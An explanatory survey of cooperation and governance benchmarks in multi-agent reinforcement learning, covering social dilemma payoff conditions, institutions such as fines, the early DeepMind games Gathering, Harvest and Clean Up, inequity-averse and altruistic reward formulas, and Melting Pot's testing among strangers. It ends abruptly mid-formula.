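# Benchmarks for cooperation and governance in multi-agent reinforcement learning: sequential social dilemmas, Melting Pot and tests that vary the institution

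## Social dilemmas and the two ways to benchmark cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. For example, farmers who share an irrigation canal would each rather leave the maintenance to their neighbours, but if they all do so, the canal silts up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of social dilemmas to test artificial agents from the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, through the learning programs of the 1990s, to the neural networks and language models of the past ten years.

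A benchmark is a standard test that makes results comparable. Benchmarks for cooperation come in two kinds. An agent-varying benchmark fixes a game and its rules and compares the agents that play it. An institution-varying benchmark fixes the agents and the underlying task and compares the rules, such as taxes, contracts or voting. Both kinds draw on the same few ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory.

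### Learning agents in a shared world

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The agent isn't told which actions are good, so it tries them and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over time.

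In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) name two difficulties this creates in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. First, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it are also learning, so a policy that brought high rewards early in training may bring low ones later. Second, it is hard to work out how much of a reward each agent's own action caused. Social dilemmas add a difficulty of timing, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Selfish behaviour brings immediate rewards but does its damage much later, and an agent that learns by trial and error has trouble connecting the two.

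The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game. It has N players and the following parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment (where the players stand, which apples are on the trees);
- an observation function, which gives each player its own partial view of the state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function, which takes the current state and the actions of all the players together and returns the probability of each possible next state;
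- one reward function per player, which also depends on the state and on everybody's actions.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones. In the games Hughes and colleagues use, for example, five players each see a window of 15 by 15 squares and choose among eight to ten actions at every step.

Each player tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is its reward now, r₁ its reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set γ to 0.99 by default. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, so even a perfectly informed learner gives delayed damage less weight than immediate damage.

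### The payoffs that make a dilemma

The simplest Markov game has a single state, which everyone can see. With two players and two actions, "cooperate" and "defect", it reduces to a two-by-two table of payoffs, a matrix game, and four letters describe it. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one of them cooperates, the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector T, the temptation. In the 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues the game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

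1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S. Without this, two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn at least as much as two steady cooperators.
4. T > R or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition supplies the reason to defect. The inequality T > R goes by the name of greed, since a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S by the name of fear, since a player loses by cooperating alone. Neither word refers to a feeling. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, treats both strictly as payoff differences, which makes it possible to say how much greed or fear a game contains. Here are the three standard examples with the payoffs from the 2017 paper:

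| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. In Chicken, the best reply to a defector is to give way and take 1 instead of 0, so greed is the only reason to defect. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is doubt about what the other player will do. The formal class is somewhat wider than the everyday definition, because only in the Prisoner's Dilemma does each player gain by defecting in every case. This matters when designing rules, because a believable assurance may be enough for players in a Stag Hunt but would do nothing against greed.

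In their 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation in a simulated world as a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, and they give a method for estimating the four payoffs. The experimenter chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how aggressive a policy is, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The experimenter then pairs two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each, and records the long-run payoffs as estimates of R, P, S and T. If these estimates meet the four conditions from at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma, meaning a social dilemma played out over many steps. Strictly, the label applies to the game together with the two chosen sets of policies, so a different measure of behaviour or different thresholds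 could change whether the game qualifies.

### More than two players

With five or eight players the payoff table becomes unmanageable. Hughes and colleagues replace it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. Write C(k) for the average payoff of the cooperators in a group where k players cooperate, and D(k) for the average payoff of the defectors in that group. The game is then a sequential social dilemma if:

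1. C(N) > D(0): all cooperating beats all defecting.
2. C(N) > C(1): all cooperating beats being the only cooperator.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues write C(0) on the right-hand side of the second condition, and Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *OpenSocialJax*. The term should be C(1), the payoff of a lone cooperator, because a group without cooperators has no cooperator payoff. The list of conditions also has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, so it admits games in which the group earns most when only some members cooperate and the others do something else useful.

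A small game with the same payoffs as the three-player public goods game in *CoopEval* illustrates these conditions. Three players each hold one coin, worth 1 to its owner. A player may keep the coin or put it into a common pot, and every coin in the pot pays 0.5 to each of the three players, including the giver.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the coin |
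|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Keeping the coin pays 0.5 more in every line, because a kept coin is worth 1 to its owner and a contributed coin returns only 0.5. But each kept coin also leaves each of the other two players 0.5 worse off. Each player ends with 1.0 if all three keep their coins, for a group total of 3.0, and with 1.5 if all contribute, for a total of 4.5. The conditions hold, since C(3) = 1.5 exceeds both D(0) = 1.0 and C(1) = 0.5. There is fear, because a lone contributor gets 0.5 while the other two get 1.5, and there is greed, because a lone keeper gets 2.0 while the two contributors get 1.0. The dilemma exists only if each contributed coin pays every player more than a third and less than 1. At 1 or more, a player would lose nothing by contributing, and at a third or less, the group would gain nothing from the pot.

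In a public goods dilemma, some players must make a sacrifice to provide a benefit that everyone enjoys. The best-known example in multi-agent reinforcement learning is Clean Up, a simulated world where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source. In a commons dilemma, the shared resource already exists, but it is ruined if everyone takes freely from it. In Commons Harvest, for example, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that players have picked bare.

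Players cooperate in Clean Up by cleaning the water, and in Commons Harvest by limiting how much they harvest. A group that has neglected the water can still send someone to clean it, but a bare patch in Commons Harvest stays bare until the game restarts. Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal, meaning that a defecting policy always earns the most over a short enough period.

### What counts as an institution

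Besides the game and its players, an experimenter can change the rules between the players. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) follow economists and political scientists in calling such structure an institution. They say an institution involves "a system of beliefs, norms, or rules" that determines which game a group's members are playing, that is, what each can do and what outcomes follow, and so produces stable patterns of behaviour. The simplest kind is a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, which coordinates people who want the same thing. Where interests partly conflict, a group may back its expectations with social rewards and sanctions, turning the convention into a norm. More elaborate and formal institutions assign roles, powers and resources. Institutions can emerge from repeated interactions with nobody in charge, or have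 a central authority that makes the rules.

This definition is too broad for a benchmark, because an experimenter can impose a rule but can hardly impose a belief. It is more useful to define an institution as the rules that govern an interaction, which set who may do what, who sees what, and what follows from each choice. Under this narrower definition, a norm that agents work out among themselves during play counts as part of their behaviour. A mechanism is one specific, formally stated institution added to a game, such as a contract that moves payoffs from one player to another.

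Each of these rules changes part of the Markov game. A ban removes an action from a player's action set. A tax or a fine changes the reward functions. A disclosure rule changes what the players observe. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) isolates the effect of disclosure. Four language-model agents request shares of 100 units of computing power, and no request counts for more than 30. Two of the conditions differ only in whether the agents know this limit.

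Strictly speaking, changing the institution therefore changes the Markov game. An institution-varying benchmark compares several games that share a task, so somebody has to decide which rules belong to the task and which to the institution. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint about groups that pool evidence, defines the institution as a set of rules about information: who may see and report what, which reports the group accepts, how accepted reports update a shared record, and how that record reaches whoever makes the decision. It treats rewards as part of the task. Read literally, this definition would make a new tax rate a new task, which doesn't help someone who wants to compare taxes, so the boundary has to depend on the question being studied.

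In the coin game, the size of a fine can determine whether it helps or harms the players. Suppose that a player who keeps the coin must pay a fine of 0.6, and that the money leaves the game. Keeping the coin used to pay 0.5 more than contributing it, but now pays 0.1 less. Players who care only about their own payoff will contribute, and each ends with 1.5. With a fine of 0.3, keeping still pays 0.2 more, so all three players keep their coins and pay the fine. Each ends with 0.7, which is less than they would have without the rule.

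### One table, two readings

Every experiment on cooperation fills in part of a table with agents in the columns and institutions in the rows. The table below covers the coin game with three simple kinds of agent. Each cell gives the payoff per player when three agents of the same kind play together.

| Institution | Always contributes | Maximises its own payoff | Never contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
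| No fine | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine of 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fine of 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

An agent-varying benchmark corresponds to one row of the table. The top row correctly ranks the unconditional contributors first, but it gives the other two kinds of agent the same score even though they are quite different. Only the bottom row separates them. An institution-varying benchmark corresponds to one column. The middle column suggests that a small fine does harm and a larger one repairs the game, but fines make matters steadily worse in the right-hand column and have no effect in the left-hand one. Both the best agent and the best rule can change from one part of the table to another.

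Han writes the table as a function, Y(e, I, m), which gives performance on task instance e under institution I with a reasoner of capability m. One can vary m with I fixed, or vary I with m fixed. These comparisons correspond fairly closely to Dafoe and colleagues' distinction between the individual perspective, which is about making one agent better at cooperating, and the planner perspective, which is about the welfare of a whole population and usually works through policies and institutions. Someone who builds agents will mostly want to compare agents under the same institution, while someone who runs a marketplace for other people's agents will mostly want to compare institutions with the same agents.

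Comparing results down a column, unlike along a row, requires the agent to be the same under every rule. This is difficult with reinforcement learning because a policy learned with one set of observations and actions may not run with another, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The learning algorithm can stay the same, however, and either start training afresh or continue training under each rule. Tewolde and colleagues see an advantage in language models here, since they can read a description of an unfamiliar rule and act on it without retraining. The description must then be controlled. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, gives the models the same prompt under every rule except for the clause that states the rule.

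Most of the older work compares learning algorithms while keeping the rules among players fixed. The first sequential social dilemmas, from 2017 and 2018, put learning agents into games such as Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The experimenters varied physical features of the game world, such as how soon food grows back, but not the rules. Melting Pot also compares algorithms under fixed rules. It tests trained agents alongside unfamiliar agents, which are the same for every algorithm. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the entrants supplied the algorithms. SocialJax offers faster versions of the same kind of game and supports the same kind of comparison.

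OpenSocialJax is a row reading spread over many worlds, though it can resemble a column because each episode draws its hidden rules from tens of millions of combinations. These rules concern matters such as which tools remove which kind of waste, and Guo and colleagues average over the draws to compare language models.

The AI Economist compares tax rules over a population of agents that keep learning, so the learning method stays constant while the agents' behaviour changes. GovSim, where language models share a resource, compares models and also runs them with and without added rules. CoopEval runs the same language models under each mechanism it tests, which allows comparisons across both models and mechanisms.

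The 2026 experiments that change one rule at a time are designed to compare rules while holding the agents fixed, though several repeat the comparison with more than one model. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) tests eight forms of governance with three language models, using office and research tasks rather than social dilemmas. Chen's grid, the most complete of this group, tests seven populations of language-model agents under each of five rules about who bears the loss when a group falls short of its goal. It repeats every combination in 228 versions of the game, which differ in how much each agent owns and how much the group must raise.

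## Gathering, Wolfpack, Commons Harvest and Clean Up: the first games

Three papers by DeepMind researchers, two from 2017 and one from 2018, introduced the games that the later benchmarks build on. In each game, players walk, turn and fire beams on a two-dimensional grid, usually in episodes of 1,000 steps.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the player who picks it and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. The shooter gets no direct reward for this, but it has the apples to itself until the rival returns.

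Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps in many versions of the game, which differed in how fast the apples grew back and how long two hits kept a player out. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. The paper calls the length of a removal the "conflict cost", but a longer removal hurts the player who was hit and gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. Where apples grew back very quickly, the agents didn't learn to attack, since one player couldn't have eaten them all.

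In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. The rationale is that two wolves can defend a carcass against scavengers better than one. Cooperating means hunting together, measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose with the bonus for joint captures and with the capture radius. The agents learned to hunt together in two ways. Either the wolves met first and chased the prey as a pair, or one wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner.

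To estimate the payoffs R, P, S and T, Leibo and colleagues in practice sorted policies by their training conditions rather than by thresholds on a measure of behaviour. In Gathering, policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperative, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals counted as defecting. In Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from worlds with a large radius and bonus, and the defecting ones from worlds with a small radius and bonus. The researchers then matched policies from the two sets, one episode at a time, until the average rewards settled, which gave one payoff table for each setting of the game.

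Most of the Gathering tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive players keep removing each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player who faces an aggressive one never does. The Wolfpack tables included all three classic games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

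These tables compare two policies that were already trained, and some of the difference in payoff may come from skill. A policy that learned to be peaceful where apples were plentiful may also be bad at finding them when they are scarce. The tables also can't show what an agent would gain by learning a third policy.

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection became more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, defection is harder because an aggressive player has to aim at a moving target, while a peaceful one can mostly ignore its rival. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a pair has to coordinate, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. A payoff table can't show this effect, because two games with the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs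 can differ in which choice takes more skill.

In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering this makes sense, because shooting takes time now but brings more reward later, when the rival is gone. Agents defected less in both games when they had a larger store of past experience to learn from.

These findings come from agents trained in 2017, whose default networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each agent treated the other as part of its environment. The findings provide little evidence of what a more capable agent would do in the same games, except that its behaviour could depend on which option is harder to carry out.

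### Commons Harvest

In Gathering, apples grow back whatever the players do. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on the apples that the players leave standing. They called their game the commons game. Hughes and colleagues changed some of the numbers and called it Harvest, and Melting Pot, which has its own versions, calls it Commons Harvest. At every step, an empty spot regains its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples stand within a distance of two squares:

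| Apples nearby | Probability in the 2017 game | Probability in the 2018 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A small isolated patch shows the effect of the 2017 numbers. It has five apples arranged in a plus sign, so each is within two squares of all the others. A player who strips the patch gets five apples and then nothing until the episode ends. A player who picks two and leaves three has two empty spots, each of which refills with probability 0.05 per step. If the player then picks only what grows back, the patch yields 0.1 apples per step on average, or about 100 in an episode. Leaving four apples would halve this rate, and leaving only two would cut it to 0.03 apples per step.

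With a discount factor of 0.99, restraint is worth about 12 apples at the start (2 picked at once and about 10 for later apples), against 5 for stripping the patch, so a player alone with the patch should hold back. If three players share the harvest equally, restraint is worth only about 4 apples to each, and any of them would do better to take all 5. Impatience can also ruin the patch without any rivals, because at a discount factor of 0.9 restraint is worth only about 3 apples.

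Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. When they put twelve agents on a larger map, the agents had trouble harvesting sustainably.

### Four measures of how a group is doing

When many agents learn at once, one agent's reward is a poor measure of how the group is doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four social outcome metrics, which many later studies have adopted. Let N be the number of players, T the number of steps in the episode, and Rᵢ the total reward of player i.

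- Efficiency is the group's reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). The double sum runs over all ordered pairs of players, so it counts each pair twice.
- Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which player i receives a positive reward.
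- Peace is the average number of players in the game at any moment: P = (NT − K) / T, where K is the total number of steps that players spend removed from the game.

Reported values are usually averages over many episodes. A toy example has three players and ten steps. Player 1 picks apples at steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, player 2 at steps 1 and 3, and player 3 at step 7. At step 5, player 1 hits player 2 with a beam that keeps player 2 out of the game for three steps.

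The totals are 5, 2 and 1, so U = 8/10 = 0.8. The differences between the players are 3, 4 and 1, which makes the double sum 16, and E = 1 − 16/(2 × 3 × 8) = 0.67. The average picking times are 6, 2 and 7, so S = 5. Finally, P = (30 − 3)/10 = 2.7.

If nobody fires and each player picks one apple at step 1 and another at step 2, the orchard is then bare.

| | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
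|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player attacks, apples last | 0.8 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Nobody attacks, apples run out | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Each episode is better on two measures and worse on two, so ranking them requires deciding how much each measure should count.

Papers also define these measures differently, so their scores are not always comparable. Peace runs from 0 to N in the original formula. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026), which uses the four measures as training targets, also divides peace by N so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale the first episode scores 0.9 for peace. The original equality measure never reaches 0, because it equals 1/N when one player takes everything, or 0.5 in a two-player game. Wei and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N − 1 in the denominator, which lowers the first episode's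 equality score from 0.67 to 0.5. In the 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues, P stands for the amount of waste that players clean up, not peace.

A high score on a single measure can also mean little. Sustainability reaches its maximum if each player picks one apple at the last step. Equality does not measure how much there is to share. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a case in Clean Up, with code written by a language model, where everyone cleans and nobody eats, which gives an equality of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87. The equality formula also gives a value above 1 if fines push the group's total below zero while the players' returns differ.

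### How the commons recovered

The twelve agents on the open map went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents spent roughly 900 episodes wandering about and picking the apples they came across. The apple stock stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents got no benefit from firing their beams and soon stopped, so the peace measure rose.

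They were also learning to head for the densest patches, which led to the second phase, the tragedy. Each agent had become better at harvesting, but together they picked the apples too fast for them to grow back. At the worst point, they had stripped the map bare by about halfway through the episode, and they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, in a phase that the original paper calls maturity. According to that paper, they recovered because the agents were removing one another from the map. In this game, a single hit from the beam removes a player for 25 steps. When apples became scarce, the agents learned that removing a rival left more for themselves, and they kept doing it when apples were more plentiful. With fewer players on the map at any moment, the apples had time to grow back.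 Efficiency and sustainability climbed to slightly above their starting levels while peace fell steadily. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. This explanation differs from that of Caftory and colleagues, who describe the phase as a move to harvesting strategies that balance immediate reward with preservation.

The beam also let agents own land, in effect. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire it. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven mostly ruined the rest. The armed agent moved over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples.

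Perolat and colleagues then gave everyone a beam again and added walls. They compared four maps: one with single-entrance walled regions, one with the same layout but denser apples in one region, one with extra entrances, and one without interior walls. Inequality was higher on the two single-entrance maps, where the first agent to learn how to keep others out got far more than its share. Its lead faded over time if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one was richer. Learning first brought no advantage of this kind on the other two maps.

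Tagging was itself a dilemma, too. After 3,000 episodes, the experimenters compared policies that used the beam with policies that didn't, in groups with every mix of the two. An agent earned more reward by using the beam, however many others used it, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the group's total reward was highest when seven members didn't use it.

Taking the beam away, or giving it to only one agent, changes who may do what, so these comparisons are the closest the early games came to testing an institution. Perolat and colleagues wanted instead to model how people manage fisheries and pastures, and they point out that their agents can't bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official, as people do.

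### Clean Up

In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues built for five players, apple growth depends on a river in another part of the map. New waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth falls linearly as the waste builds up and stops when the river is saturated. Every episode starts just past this point, so no apples grow until a player cleans the river.

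A player removes waste with a cleaning beam, which earns nothing. The beam has a short range, so a player who cleans has to leave the apples to the others. (The paper's supplement gives the probability of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river. Read literally, this would make apples more common in dirtier water. The description in the main text requires something like 0.125(1 − x), with x equal to 1 at full saturation.)

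Hughes and colleagues also replaced the beam that removes players with one that fines them, in both Clean Up and their version of Harvest. A successful fine subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, so together they lose as much reward as 51 apples provide.

To check that the games were social dilemmas, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate or free-ride and measured every agent's reward. In Harvest, they made agents cooperate by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they made agents free-ride by removing their cleaning beam, and gave the other agents a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. In both games, the rewards met the conditions for a social dilemma.

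### Guilt and envy as rewards

Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues left the games alone and changed the reward from which the agents learned. They started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. If rᵢ is what player i receives, its subjective reward is

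uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The α term lowers the reward of a player who has less than others, and the β term lowers the reward of a player who has more. The paper loosely calls them envy and guilt.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Suppose that one of five players has a reward of 3 and the other four have 1 each. Guilt then subtracts 0.05/4 × 8 = 0.1 from the reward of the player with 3, and envy subtracts 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 from the reward of each of the others.

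The formula assumes that everyone is paid at the same moment. In a game with many steps, it would make a player feel guilty for eating an apple just before its neighbour does. The agents therefore compare smoothed rewards, eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t), in which past apples gradually fade. Here γ is the discount factor and λ a setting that controls the speed of fading. Every agent can see everybody's smoothed reward. (The paper's printed formula has a wrong index in the guilt term, which should compare eᵢ with eⱼ.)

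Smoothing explains how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can matter. Suppose smoothed rewards fade by 5 per cent per step, and one player eats an apple while the others eat nothing. That player loses 0.05 at once, 0.0475 at the next step, and so on. The losses add up to 0.05/0.05 = 1, which cancels the apple's whole value.

Guilt solved the problem in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group's return was high. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. The group lost a large part of its harvest to these fines.

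Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by how clear a signal each feeling gives. A guilty agent in Clean Up quickly learns that cleaning reduces its guilt, since it creates apples for others. In Harvest, the agent must learn to leave certain apples alone, but guilt depends too much on the changing layout of the apples for it to learn this. A fine, by contrast, comes when and where the offence happens. Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by delaying the guilt signal in Clean Up and the envy signal in Harvest, and the benefits disappeared.

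They also give a simple model of guilt. Suppose that, in the short run, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d greater than c, and that x of the N players cooperate. The defector then earns (d − c)x/N more than the group's average. If guilt subtracts g times this lead from the defector's reward, cooperating pays better once gx/N exceeds 1. So g has to be greater than 1, and many players must already be cooperating. With a weight of 0.05 per step, g exceeds 1 only if the smoothed rewards fade by less than 5 per cent per step. The model fits the finding that guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, as noted in the paper, and the experimenter has to choose the right mix of agents for each game.

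The improvement also depended on the set-up. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested inequity-averse agents in pairs instead of groups of five, with a different learning algorithm and a version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Efficiency was 0.14, barely above the 0.12 of selfish agents. In Harvest it was 0.43, below the 0.49 of selfish agents, although that comparison used a single random seed.

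Wei and colleagues proposed combining fairness with altruism, meaning a direct interest in the rewards of others. Their agents maximize (αR_self^ρ + (1 − α)R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the R's are future rewards and α is the weight an agent gives to its own. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalize inequality more. With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, efficiency in Clean Up rose to 0.31, and both agents cleaned regularly in nine runs out of ten. In Harvest, efficiency was 0.72.

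### Altruism and fairness in 2026

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, take up the same combination with a different formula. Each agent i maximizes

log Vᵢ + α Σ log Vⱼ,

where V is a player's expected discounted reward and the sum runs over the other players. Here α is the degree of altruism, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that counts everyone equally. The formula of Wei and colleagues approaches the same form as ρ goes to 0, apart from the scale of the weights.

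The logarithms favor more equal splits, because maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing a product. At α = 1, two agents would therefore prefer to split ten apples 5–5 (product 25) rather than 9–1 (product 9), but they would still prefer 9–3 (product 27) to 5–5. Economists and network engineers call this compromise between the total and its distribution proportional fairness.

For the two-player games, Xu and colleagues calculate the minimum altruism that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium as α = (log T − log R) / (log R − log S) when T is greater than R, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs have to be positive, so a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0 and T = 4 needs a constant added to every payoff first. Adding 1 gives a threshold of log(5/4)/log(4) = 0.16, and adding 10 gives 0.28. With a plain weighted sum, the threshold would be 1/3 whichever constant was added. The altruism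 required therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of constant, which is awkward for a quantity that is supposed to describe the dilemma itself.

The experiment used the SocialJax version of Clean Up with seven agents and episodes of only 100 steps, so that starting near the apples or the river would matter. With α = 1, the group learned to collect about 120 apples per episode, and the seven agents ate similar amounts. Agents trained to maximize the plain sum of everyone's rewards levelled off near 40 apples, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Only two of them learned to harvest, and the other five cleaned or did nothing. If those two ate all the apples, a coefficient of 0.8 means one of them ate about four fifths of the total.

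Agents that maximize the total end up with a third of it, which Xu and colleagues attribute to difficulty in learning. Under the summed reward, an agent gets credit for every apple that anyone eats, whatever it was doing at the time, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions help. Their formula divides the signal from each player by that player's expected reward, which reduces the noise. This would also explain why, surprisingly, α = 0.7 produced the most apples with the better of their two learning algorithms, while α = 1 did worst on both apples and equality. At α = 0.2 the harvest also dropped, because the agents were less inclined to coordinate the cleaning. The Gini coefficient stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 throughout.

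The threefold advantage may not hold in general. Training lasted 300,000 steps, compared with the 40 million that Leibo and colleagues used for Gathering. Xu and colleagues note that seven agents put too little pressure on the apples at the chosen regrowth rate, and that the summed-reward agents should have had a stronger learning algorithm. The later paper *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares fair objectives with summed rewards under more advanced algorithms, in both Clean Up and Harvest. Stronger fairness settings generally made the outcome more equal, though training became unstable at the highest one. In Clean Up, agents trained with the new fair algorithms collected hardly more apples than the summed-reward agents, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from the weak baseline.

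## Melting Pot: testing trained agents among strangers

Xu and colleagues tested their agents in the groups they had trained in, which gives a self-play score. Most of the experiments with the early games also report self-play scores. These scores can mislead because agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, so they may do well as a group but badly with other agents.

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found that agents that did better in self-play could do much worse among strangers. They trained two sets of agents with the same design in an eight-player Stag Hunt, one on the group's average reward and the other on each agent's own reward. In self-play, the first set earned 41.6 per player and the second 29.5. The researchers then placed single agents from each set among seven strangers that mostly hunted hares, which made hunting stags pointless. The agents trained on the average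 reward earned 2.4, and the others earned 26.4.

Melting Pot is a benchmark that tests whether trained agents can cope with unfamiliar players. Researchers routinely test image classifiers in a similar way, on pictures that were not in the training data. In reinforcement learning, building a new test environment takes about as much work as making a new computer game. But in a game with several players, the other players are part of each agent's environment, so replacing them creates a new test within an existing game. The replacements can also be trained with reinforcement learning.

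Leibo and colleagues use the example of a company that makes self-driving cars to explain what they want to measure. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and their share could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its product. Its cars therefore have to drive well both among strangers, including humans, and among many copies of themselves.

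### From substrate to scenario

Melting Pot calls the simulated world without its players a substrate. This covers the map, the objects, the physics and the rewards. The agents under test are the focal population, and the strangers are the background population. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario. A test proceeds as follows:

1. A researcher chooses a training algorithm and lets it train a population of agents on the substrate, for as long as the researcher likes.
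2. The training can use any method, and it may even give agents access to what the others see and earn. The agents will have to manage without this information in the test.
3. The training never includes the background population.
4. The researcher stops all learning, places agents from the focal population in the scenarios with the strangers, and records their rewards.

The last step is called zero-shot testing because the agents get no practice with the strangers. They can still react during an episode, since a policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. The world is familiar to the agents, and each substrate has its own population. Melting Pot therefore measures how well agents deal with new partners, but provides little evidence about whether they could handle a new game.

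The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average total reward of the agents under test:

R̄ = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

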